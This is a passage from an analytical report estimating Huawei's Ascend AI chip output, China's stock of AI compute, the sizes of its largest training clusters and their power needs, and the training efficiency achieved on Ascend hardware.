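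One small cluster does not rule out large deliveries elsewhere, and chips often ship well before anyone switches them on. If Huawei delivered no 950DTs in 2026, its total would fall by only 18%, but the number of chips with Chinese HBM would fall to zero.

### How other forecasts compare

Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall in 2026 once the foreign HBM ran out. They thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI's total is much higher mainly because Epoch AI also counts 750,000 chips without HBM and estimates that more of the stockpile is unused.

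This agreement on the memory limit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis and estimates past Huawei shipments by combining outside analysts' estimates.

The behaviour of buyers and sellers is better evidence. In trade talks in 2025, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. China Economic Review, citing Reuters, reports that by September 2026 Huawei had raised the 950DT's price by 20–50% in two months as HBM costs rose sharply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, which it would have no reason to do if it were short of logic dies.

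McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is less confident about logic chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he suggests that the 950 is slower than the 910C possibly because SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips in volume. That is possible, but the better yield of smaller dies would also explain the lower speed.

His median case has Huawei making 1 million chips in 2026, split equally between 910Cs and 950s, and 2 million 950s in 2027. His aggressive case doubles both figures. In H100-equivalents, the two cases for 2026 come to about 650,000 and 1.3 million, and Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 falls between them. His median of 400,000 chips for 2025 was probably too low. Epoch AI's central estimate for that year is now 800,000, the same as his aggressive case, which he described as double the highest public estimates.

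Reported figures for Huawei's own plans are not much higher. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, admitted that production could not meet demand even within China (SETN, *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, 2026).

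The largest published estimate is from Patel and colleagues, who calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM. At an 18% die yield, this would take about 72,000 wafers a month, more than all of SMIC's advanced capacity, so they must have assumed much better yields.

### Chinese logic with Chinese memory, 2027 to 2030

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's production of fast training chips depends on CXMT, XMC and smugglers. The table leaves out both smuggled HBM and chips that do not use HBM, such as the 950PR.

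| Year | HBM wafers a month, at year end | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | Huawei's output from Chinese HBM (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 (CXMT) | 75% | 120,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 (CXMT) | 70% | 300,000–500,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 (CXMT) | 65% | just under 1 million |
| 2030, optimistic | 600,000 (all of China) | not specified | 12–18 million |

The figures for 2028 and 2030 come from Epoch AI. The range for 2027 is a rough calculation that assumes the yields from the memory example and even growth in CXMT's capacity through each year. The result depends on how much memory Huawei puts in each chip. The same calculation gives only about 550,000 H100-equivalents for 2028, so Epoch AI's figure seems to require CXMT's overall HBM yield to rise from about 25% to more than 40%. That would be ordinary progress for a new memory product, but CXMT has not yet stabilised its supply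 of eight-layer stacks, and twelve-layer stacks are harder to make.

The estimate for 2030 is much less certain. It assumes that China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million in one outside forecast, and use 30% of them for HBM. It also relies on guesses about the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, for which no specifications exist.

Logic could become the limit by then. If computing speed rises in proportion to the higher transistor density of SMIC's N+4 process and yields stay at 35%, making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 80,000 to 125,000 logic wafers a month, while SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2027 should be about 80,000. Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the limit only through 2028 and notes that its figures would become upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first.

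### What could change the forecast

Several developments could increase the supply of HBM. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, a faster type of HBM, and could mass-produce it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Huawei is about to present an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the stacks Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A better design could make each stack faster, but a manufacturer would still have to produce the DRAM and stack it with an acceptable yield.

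The quickest way to get more computing power may be to avoid HBM. If a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, it can supply about seven 950PRs. Making a million more 950PRs a year would take about 12,000 DRAM wafers a month, or 3–4% of CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026, and about 4,000 logic wafers a month. This would add 500,000 H100-equivalents, four times what Chinese HBM supports in 2026. But the 950PR's slow memory makes it a weaker chip for training and for generating long answers. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips of this kind, but that a severe memory shortage could change those plans.

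Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would also raise output, but not of chips whose logic and memory are both Chinese-made. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it buys in China. Output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, and the memory alone would cost more than $40 billion. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by 2028 because Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others are expanding their own chip production. It could fall further if the government supports several suppliers.

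Equipment controls are a more serious threat. CXMT has to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, which takes extra tools for vertical connections and stacking. It stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024, but Patel and colleagues argue that well-targeted controls could still slow the conversion greatly. Better DRAM also requires finer printing. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* concludes that CXMT can probably copy the methods its American competitor Micron used to avoid extreme-ultraviolet machines. Those methods would work for about two generations of DRAM beyond the one CXMT mainly uses now. After that, yields would probably be very poor.

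### The stock at the end of 2026

A training run can use chips from several years' production, so the stock matters more than one year's output. Using Epoch AI's shipment data, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs produced before 2026, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 brings the total to 2.75 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 1.6 million H100s. Under stricter definitions of "Chinese-made", the stock is much smaller.

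| Meaning | Chips included | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed | All 910Bs, 910Cs and 950s | 1.6 million |
| Chinese-logic | All 950s, and 910Bs and 910Cs with SMIC dies | 0.7–1.0 million |
| All-Chinese | 950PRs, and 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 0.5 million |

The range for chips with Chinese-made logic dies depends on how many dies Huawei obtained from TSMC. The 910Bs and 910Cs in the total contain about 2.8 million logic dies, and Huawei would have needed almost 3.5 million to allow for packaging failures. Patel and colleagues say TSMC supplied more than 2.9 million, while Blablová and Rahman put it at over 2 million. If Huawei used all the TSMC dies, SMIC made between a sixth and two-fifths of the dies in these older chips. TSMC's dies could have been enough for every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025.

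The all-Chinese figure assumes that CXMT makes the 950PR's memory. Three-quarters of that stock is 950PRs. The chips with HBM amount to only 120,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer if the 950DT is late.

Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, so some of these chips will not yet be installed at the end of the year. Leaving out two months of 2026 output to allow for installation lowers the Chinese-designed stock to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The database does not subtract failed or retired chips, but this probably matters little because most Ascends are less than three years old. Assuming the same margin of error as for past shipments, the usable stock is between 0.9 million and 2.1 million H100-equivalents, spread among many owners.

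Other Chinese designers add comparatively little. ChinaTalk's counts for nine of them total about 1.2 million chips but only 204,000 H100-equivalents, because most of the chips are slow. Some of the counts stop in mid-2025. Alibaba's chip company T-Head leads with 70,500 H100-equivalents, followed by Cambricon with 44,000, Hygon with 26,600 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 25,800. Cambricon will probably be the most important of these for training. Its next chip, provisionally called the 690, has the same memory problem as the 950DT, and the company raised the quoted price by 20–30% over the summer of 2026.

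## How many chips one developer can gather in one place

Huawei will have made about 2.75 million Ascend chips by the end of 2026, but cloud companies, telecoms carriers, state computing centres, internet companies and model developers all hold some of them. The size of a training run depends on how many chips one developer can get and connect.

Many Chinese developers are competing for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in 2026 that the United States has about three companies building foundation models, while China has "far too many" and spreads its resources thin. Momentum Works (2026) translated the remark from a leaked transcript that Liang has not confirmed.

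Competition for chips grew during 2026. The 910C had sold out in China by late August (Amanda Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). In November, new US rules tightened Chinese access to advanced chips and overseas data centres, and Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are now moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers (TechNode, *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers*, 2026). One of them might build a larger Ascend cluster as a result, but smaller developers would find chips even harder to get.

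A company that gathers many chips must divide them among its uses, as American companies do. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. Google owns more hardware, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have similar businesses to support.

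If one Chinese developer had 10–15% of China's usable Ascend stock, it would have the equivalent of 140,000–210,000 H100s. Keeping half for research and development, as OpenAI does, would leave the equivalent of 70,000–105,000 H100s, or roughly 90,000–140,000 910Cs. Nobody outside China's AI developers knows whether any of them has that large a share, but that many 910Cs would be close to the size of the largest Ascend sites analysts have found.

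### Horinger

The best-documented site is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images and public documents.

Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they calculated that these buildings could support 286 MW of IT power, the electricity that goes to servers and network equipment.

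To check whether the buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that turning fan blades leave in satellite images. Three of the four showed signs of operation.

Because the images cannot show what is inside the buildings, Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that four months pass between sale and installation. They estimated that the three working buildings held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). If the central estimate is right, Horinger held about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

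Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry for the site, gives running totals that can be separated by building:

| Building | In operation | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | Late December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (expected) | 135 | 37,000 |

Epoch AI puts the first four buildings at 216 MW in total. Their cooling could support 286 MW, but Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are full, which is the reported average for the Horinger area.

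Building 5, the largest now operating, would hold about 53,000 910Cs. A developer that wanted more for one run would have to link buildings, and Epoch AI notes that buildings at the same site may not share a network. Horinger probably also serves many customers. Huawei's documents mention servers designed for training large models and for running them, so an unknown part of the campus handles users' requests.

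Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity, according to Cottier and Bye. Colossus 2 has kept growing, and Epoch AI's latest figure of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents is about 18 times Horinger's capacity. Building 6 would raise Horinger to 141,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Ulanqab and other sites

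Cottier and Bye think only two sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus in Wuhu, in eastern China, and the other is a campus that the data centre company VNET runs in Ulanqab, another part of Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the Ulanqab site has 123,000 H100-equivalents and 221 MW of IT power, and could reach 388,000 H100-equivalents and 700 MW in late 2027. VNET says the campus handles work related to training.

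The type of chip is much less certain there. Epoch AI assumes 910Cs and calls its identification of ByteDance as the owner "speculative". If each 910C is worth about 0.76 H100-equivalents, the site would need about 160,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached its present size in December 2025, so one customer would have received a quarter of all the 910Cs made before 2026. Either the owner had exceptional priority with Huawei or some of the chips are of another type, perhaps Nvidia's.

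Several newer projects are larger on paper:

- Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre for Chinese chips only and switched part of it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. It also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips.
- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reports. It intends to use them to answer users and has no current plan to train on them.
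- Huawei has announced a design, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, that would join hundreds of thousands of 950DTs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives its FP8 speed as 524 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which implies more than 500,000 chips.

None of these is close to full size. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kW per chip, plus cooling, a gigawatt would power roughly 500,000 910Cs. That is almost half of all the 910Cs Huawei will have made by the end of 2026, so Z.ai cannot have filled its site with them. DeepSeek's order equals half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026, and that forecast already looks too high. DeepSeek's site may only begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). One SuperCluster would need more 950DTs than Epoch AI expected Huawei to make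 in all of 2026.

The evidence is strongest for a cluster of about 50,000 chips. Meituan says it trained on a cluster that size, and one building at Horinger could hold that many 910Cs. Clusters of 100,000 to 160,000 chips seem possible at the largest sites if the owner moved other users out and connected the buildings. A cluster of 250,000 chips would be larger than any Ascend site now known to be running.

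### DeepSeek's 16,000 chips

In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators. He considered them equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips (the B200 and B300 generation). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies Huawei's chips as Ascend 950s and adds that larger internet companies got more.

Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes that its reporters saw, but neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed them. A Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek paused a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments. He therefore probably said something similar, although any individual number could be wrong.

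DeepSeek's allocation is also weak evidence of the most a developer could get. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that larger companies need Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also said that DeepSeek buys Ascends mainly to support a domestic hardware industry.

The four-to-one ratio is about right for inference, the work of running a trained model. To generate each token, a chip reads the model's active parameters and the stored conversation from memory, and does relatively little arithmetic on each byte. Speed therefore depends largely on memory bandwidth, and Cunningham puts the bandwidth of Nvidia's GB300 at only about twice the 950DT's. In his model of complete systems, the GB300 produces about three times the 950DT's inference output. A few hundred chips can also serve users without waiting for the rest of the cluster, so slow connections between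 distant chips matter less than in training.

Even four to one may be too generous for DeepSeek's first chips. The 950DT was not shipping when Liang spoke, so any 950s DeepSeek had received by then were probably 950PRs, which have about a fifth of the GB300's memory bandwidth.

Training depends more on arithmetic speed and on keeping the whole cluster synchronized. A GB300 is rated at 4.6 times the speed of a 950DT in 16-bit arithmetic. Cunningham estimates that it is eight to ten times as fast in actual training, because Ascend clusters use a smaller share of their rated speed and lose more time to failures.

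His example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows how much this depends on assumptions. He estimates that pre-training K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 50,000 950DTs 49 days or the same number of GB300s about five days. Those durations imply that the 950DTs average 23% of their 16-bit peak, including lost time, and the GB300s 49%. But the Beam model's pre-training on GB300s averaged only 14% by the same measure. If GB300s generally did no better, each would be worth fewer than three 950DTs. That is probably too low, because Beam activates an unusually small part of its network for each token, which tends to lower efficiency on any chip. The estimate of eight to ten 950DTs per GB300 is fair only if the Nvidia run is well tuned.

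On Cunningham's assumptions for the 950DT, a K3-sized run on 16,000 chips would take about five months, during which DeepSeek couldn't use them for anything else. He estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers already need 3–10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 chips could process 11–17 trillion a day running mostly the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model, or 3–5 trillion running the larger one, so serving those customers could take up most of the allocation.

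Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 generation, available for most of a year, would be enough to develop a K3-sized model, including experiments and post-training.

### How much power a cluster needs

Dividing Horinger's 170 MW by its 113,000 chips gives about 1.5 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the surrounding processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI works out the number of chips partly from the power, so this figure is closer to an assumption than a measurement. Cunningham similarly estimates that 16,000 chips draw 23 MW, or 1.4 kW each, in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that connects chips in groups of 384.

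The 950DT appears to need more power. Epoch AI assumes 76,000 of them will be installed in Building 6 at Horinger, which has room for 100,000 and adds 135 MW. That projection works out to about 1.8 kW per chip. At a typical site, according to Epoch AI, cooling and other equipment add 20–50% to the IT power.

| Chips | 910C, IT power (MW) | 910C, whole site (MW) | 950DT, IT power (MW) | 950DT, whole site (MW) |
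|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 18–23 | 18 | 22–27 |
| 50,000 | 75 | 90–113 | 90 | 108–135 |
| 250,000 | 375 | 450–563 | 450 | 540–675 |

Data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average, but a training run keeps its chips busy day and night, so the developer has to plan for nearly full use.

One building at Horinger already has more than enough IT power for 50,000 910Cs. No known Chinese site could run 250,000 today. VNET's campus in Ulanqab could at its projected size, but its newer buildings are taking about two years from land clearing to operation.

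### Does cheap electricity make up for inefficient chips?

Huawei has compensated for weaker chips by using more of them. A CloudMatrix 384 has five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system and almost twice the 16-bit speed, SemiAnalysis calculated. It also uses about four times the power, or 2.3 times as much for the same amount of computing (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*). The largest US and Chinese sites show a similar gap in efficiency. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 480 at Horinger and 560 at VNET's site.

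Supporters of this approach argue that China can supply the extra power because electricity is abundant and a government programme is moving data centres to western regions where it is cheap. At the present scale, power is indeed not the obstacle. All 2.75 million Ascends would need roughly 4 GW of IT power, which China's power industry can supply. That is about the same as the four largest American data centres combined, though the Ascends would provide only about 40% of those sites' computing speed.

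The higher power use of Chinese hardware reduces the financial advantage of building in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. But if Chinese hardware needs 2.3 times the power for the same speed, a US developer could match the Chinese site's computing with a 174 MW site, which would cost about $1.7 billion at the same US rate per megawatt. Chinese electricity would also have to cost less than 43% of the American price for the same computing to have a lower power bill in China.

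Cheap electricity lets China use every Ascend it can make, including old and inefficient ones, but the number of chips still limits the size of a cluster. Epoch AI considers memory the constraint on Huawei's output, and the Horinger area's racks are already about a quarter empty on average.

### Could the state assemble one national run?

The Chinese government already influences who gets chips. In late 2025 officials began intervening in how SMIC distributes its output and gave priority to Huawei, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter. Tom's Hardware, citing the same newspaper, reported that the government also barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. These measures favour Huawei and its Ascend chips, but they do not direct finished chips to a single developer.

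Beijing's decisions about Nvidia chips have so far spread the supply across companies. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in August 2026 with the government's permission, according to Moon (2026), in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*. Beijing is also drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a nationwide network of AI data centres, using at least 80% Chinese technology. The plan would create many sites, and it would take a central decision to turn one of them into an exceptionally large training cluster.

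The state could still make that decision, but it would probably have to reserve new chips or take over an existing site, because collecting Ascends from hundreds of buildings would be slow and would leave their owners' equipment idle. It also couldn't easily enlarge the cluster with chips from Cambricon or other Chinese designers. Cunningham points out that different brands use different software, communication systems and number formats, and he found little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands. But the other brands could take over experiments and inference, freeing Ascends for the main run.

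Reserving 250,000 910Cs would take 58% of Huawei's expected 910C output in 2026 and more than a fifth of the computing power of all the Ascends it makes that year. If those chips were used for inference instead of training, they could process roughly 50–75 trillion tokens a day with the larger V4 model, based on scaling up Cunningham's estimate for 16,000 chips. That is at least five times what he thinks DeepSeek's paying customers need.

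Other developers would feel the loss quickly because they are already short of chips. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 for lack of chips, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after launching K3 to keep serving existing ones. Clearing other work from a site such as VNET's for three or four months would be less disruptive than reserving most of a year's production, because the chips could return to that work afterwards. But it would limit the run to the roughly 160,000 chips that may already be there.

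## How the chips are connected and how much of their speed is used

Fifty thousand chips can train one model only if each receives the others' results in time. The network that carries those results and the software that schedules work around it largely determine the MFU, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes to useful model arithmetic. Published MFU figures for Ascend clusters range from under 12% to more than 52%, a more than fourfold difference in how much training the same chips can do in the same time.

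### Four ways to divide the work

Large models do not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 3.2 TB in BF16. The usual training method also keeps a 32-bit copy of each parameter and two running averages of its past corrections, which adds about 19 TB. All this would fill the memory of about 175 Ascend 910Cs before the model had processed any text.

Developers therefore divide the model, the text or both, usually in several ways at once:

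- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different part of the text, and the groups average their gradients (the corrections to each parameter) at every step.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among chips, which must combine their partial results several times in every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next, as on an assembly line.
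- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, and in each such layer every token travels to the chips that hold its experts and back.

A training step cannot start until the previous one has updated the parameters, so one late chip can delay all the others. Tensor and expert parallelism exchange data inside every layer, so developers try to keep them on the fastest links. Pipeline parallelism sends data only between consecutive stages, and chips can exchange gradients while they work on other layers.

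Huawei's Pangu Team trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that each server held eight directly linked chips and that tensor parallelism stayed inside the server. Eight servers formed a pipeline that trained one copy of the model, and 128 of these pipelines ran in parallel. The links between servers ran at only 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second.

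A pipeline wastes some time, called the bubble, because its last stage has nothing to do until the first text arrives, and its first stage runs out of work before the step ends. If a pipeline has p stages and receives n portions of text per step, known as micro-batches, then:

idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)

Pangu Ultra's pipelines each had eight stages and, judging by the batch size, 16 micro-batches, so its chips would have been idle 30% of the time. The team reduced this to 6.8% by giving each chip six short groups of layers instead of one long one, which lets work reach the last chip sooner. This has the same effect in the formula as multiplying n by six.

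### Huawei's large networks and Nvidia's small ones

Huawei and Nvidia both use their fastest links to connect chips in groups of limited size, and a slower network to connect the groups. Huawei's groups are much larger, according to Epoch AI figures.

| System | Chips on the fast network | Speed per chip, each way (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Shipping |
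| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Due in late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Due in the second half of 2026 |

The CloudMatrix 384 spreads its 910Cs over 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. Its network is non-blocking, so all 384 chips can send data at their full 400 GB/s at once, whichever chips receive it. Nvidia guarantees the same within a 72-chip rack. The 910C has about 0.53 GB/s of bandwidth for each TFLOP/s of peak 16-bit speed, compared with 0.40 for Nvidia's GB300.

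Epoch AI puts the speed of the Nvidia GB300's links between racks at 100 GB/s per chip, a ninth of the speed within a rack. The cluster that trained the Beam model had half that speed between racks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and the model's developers kept the communication for attention and experts within single racks. On a CloudMatrix 384, a developer can spread experts over hundreds of chips without sending tokens over a slow link.

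The Atlas 950 SuperPoD extends the fast network to 8,192 chips by arranging it in levels. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight groups. Huawei could not make a network of this size non-blocking, so although a chip can send data into the network at the advertised 1 TB/s, Huawei does not guarantee that rate all the way to a distant chip. Neighbouring chips have short, high-bandwidth connections, but data for the far side of the SuperPoD pass through several links shared with many other chips.

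Suppose, purely for illustration, that the links out of a 1,024-chip group could carry a quarter of what its chips can send. If every chip sent data to another group at the same time, each would average 250 GB/s. The real fraction depends on the network's bisection bandwidth (the capacity between two halves of the network), which Huawei has not published. It is therefore unclear whether an Atlas 950 SuperPoD would behave like one machine with 8,192 chips or like eight smaller machines with weaker links between them.

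A 50,000-chip cluster would need about 130 CloudMatrix 384s or seven Atlas 950 SuperPoDs. Either way, the developer has to fit the model to a network with at least two speeds, because links within each system are faster than links between systems.

### Splitting the model inside a SuperPoD

China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, is one of the developers that have done this. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the company's Xingchen AGI Lab pre-trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 910Cs. The lab uses HyperParallel-FSDP, a training system from Huawei and Zhejiang University. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains the system's design.

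In plain data parallelism, every group of chips holds all the parameters, which wastes memory. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits the parameters among chips that are processing different text. Before each layer, each chip collects the parameters it lacks from the others, then discards them after use. It collects them again for the backward pass, then keeps only the gradients for its own share. This saves enough memory to train without a pipeline, and so without a bubble, but it moves far more data.

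HyperParallel-FSDP splits the model's parameters only among chips in the same SuperPoD, so every SuperPoD holds a complete copy of the model. The chips constantly collect parameters from one another, and this traffic stays on the fast network within the SuperPoD. Only gradients cross between SuperPoDs. The software sends them while the chips work on other layers, and waits for the transfers to finish only once, at the end of the backward pass.

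The 285 billion parameters take up 570 GB in 16-bit form. If every chip collected all of them in both the forward and backward passes, it would receive about 1.1 TB per step, which would take 3 seconds at the 400 GB/s available inside a SuperPoD. Sun and colleagues put the speed between SuperPoDs at roughly a tenth of that, so the same transfer would take half a minute there. The gradients are only about 3 GB per chip when split across 384 chips, and exchanging them would take around 0.15 seconds even on the slower network. Actual traffic is lighter than in this rough calculation, because expert parallelism leaves most parameters where they are.

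The lab compared this arrangement with two kinds of pipeline on 1,024 processors. These were probably 512 Ascend 910Cs, since Ascend software treats each of a 910C's two dies as a separate processor and the lab mentions a 512-card test cluster elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|
| Four pipeline stages | 36.4 |
| Four pipeline stages, two groups of layers per processor | 34.2 |
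| HyperParallel-FSDP, no pipeline | 31.8 |

The total step time fell by 12.6%, which raises throughput by 14.5% (the lab's summary gives 16.1%). Almost half of the time saved came from the better pipeline schedule. Removing the pipeline stages made training 7.5% faster than it was with that schedule. According to the bubble formula, the processors in the basic pipeline were idle for 27% of each step, so removing the bubble without adding any other delay would have cut the step to about 26.5 seconds. The extra data exchange apparently cancelled more than half of the possible gain.

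The size of the gain may differ in ordinary pre-training, because this test used texts of 262,144 tokens. At 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's 17 billion active parameters, even the fastest arrangement used only about 3.5% of the peak speed of 512 chips. That count leaves out attention, which is a large part of the work at this length. Beam shows a similar pattern on Nvidia chips. Its MFU, which also leaves out attention, fell from 21% in pre-training to 13.7% with 32,000-token texts and 7.7% with 512,000-token texts.

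### MFU on Ascend clusters

Three other reports give MFU for large models on Ascends. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Pangu Team, which also trained Pangu Ultra. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes how it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro further on 910Cs. Sun and colleagues tested HyperParallel-FSDP on one dense and one mixture-of-experts model. In the table, which also includes Beam for comparison, "sparse" means mixture-of-experts.

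| Model | Parameters | Chips | Starting MFU | Best MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, dense | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends | 43% | over 52% |
| Test model, dense | 7 billion | 64 910Cs | 35.7% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sparse | 1.6 trillion | 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system | 11.67% | 34.22% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, sparse | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | 18.9%, on about 4,000 | 30.0% |
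| Test model, sparse | 505 billion | 384 910Cs | – | 19.1% |
| Beam, sparse | 501 billion | 6,144 GB300s | – | 21% |

Dense models reach much higher MFU because their matrix multiplications are large and regular, and because they don't have to send tokens to experts on other chips.

Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE, which reached 30.0% MFU, to suit its own chips. The team simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one with wide layers, because Ascends have a lot of arithmetic speed relative to their memory and network bandwidth. It also moved experts between chips during training so that no chip had too many tokens to process, which raised MFU by about a tenth. China Telecom's lab chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones and gained about 10% in training speed. The T-Rex team had to use DeepSeek's design unchanged. It started at 11.67% with the standard open-source settings, which is probably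 closer to what a developer would first get with a model designed for other hardware.

Huawei staff wrote or co-wrote every Ascend report in the table except *SLAI T-Rex*. Some of the tests were also short. The 19.1% figure, for example, is an average over 21 steps.

A utilization percentage also depends on the peak speed used to calculate it. Sun and colleagues' figures imply a peak of 353 TFLOP/s per die, compared with the 379 that Xue and colleagues reported for the 910C. A die with 24 cores at 1.8 GHz would reach 353, so the test may have used a slower version of the chip. It achieved a useful speed of 67 TFLOP/s per die, or 135 per chip. Multiplying the 19.1% utilization by the higher peak would overstate that speed by 7%.

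### Where the speed goes

Before improving the software, the T-Rex team measured how the chips spent their time. It recorded every kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, and added up the running times.

| Activity | Share of kernel time |
|---|---|
| Communication for tensor and data parallelism | 25.2% |
| Communication for pipeline parallelism | 19.2% |
| Communication for expert parallelism | 7.6% |
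| Other communication | 0.2% |
| Calculation and moving data within the chip | 47.8% |

Communication took 52.2% of kernel time, which is not quite the same as elapsed time because some communication can run alongside calculation. The pipeline's share also includes time that chips spent waiting for the previous stage. Expert parallelism, which sends every token across the network in each layer, took fairly little time, and the team credits the CloudMatrix's fast links for this.

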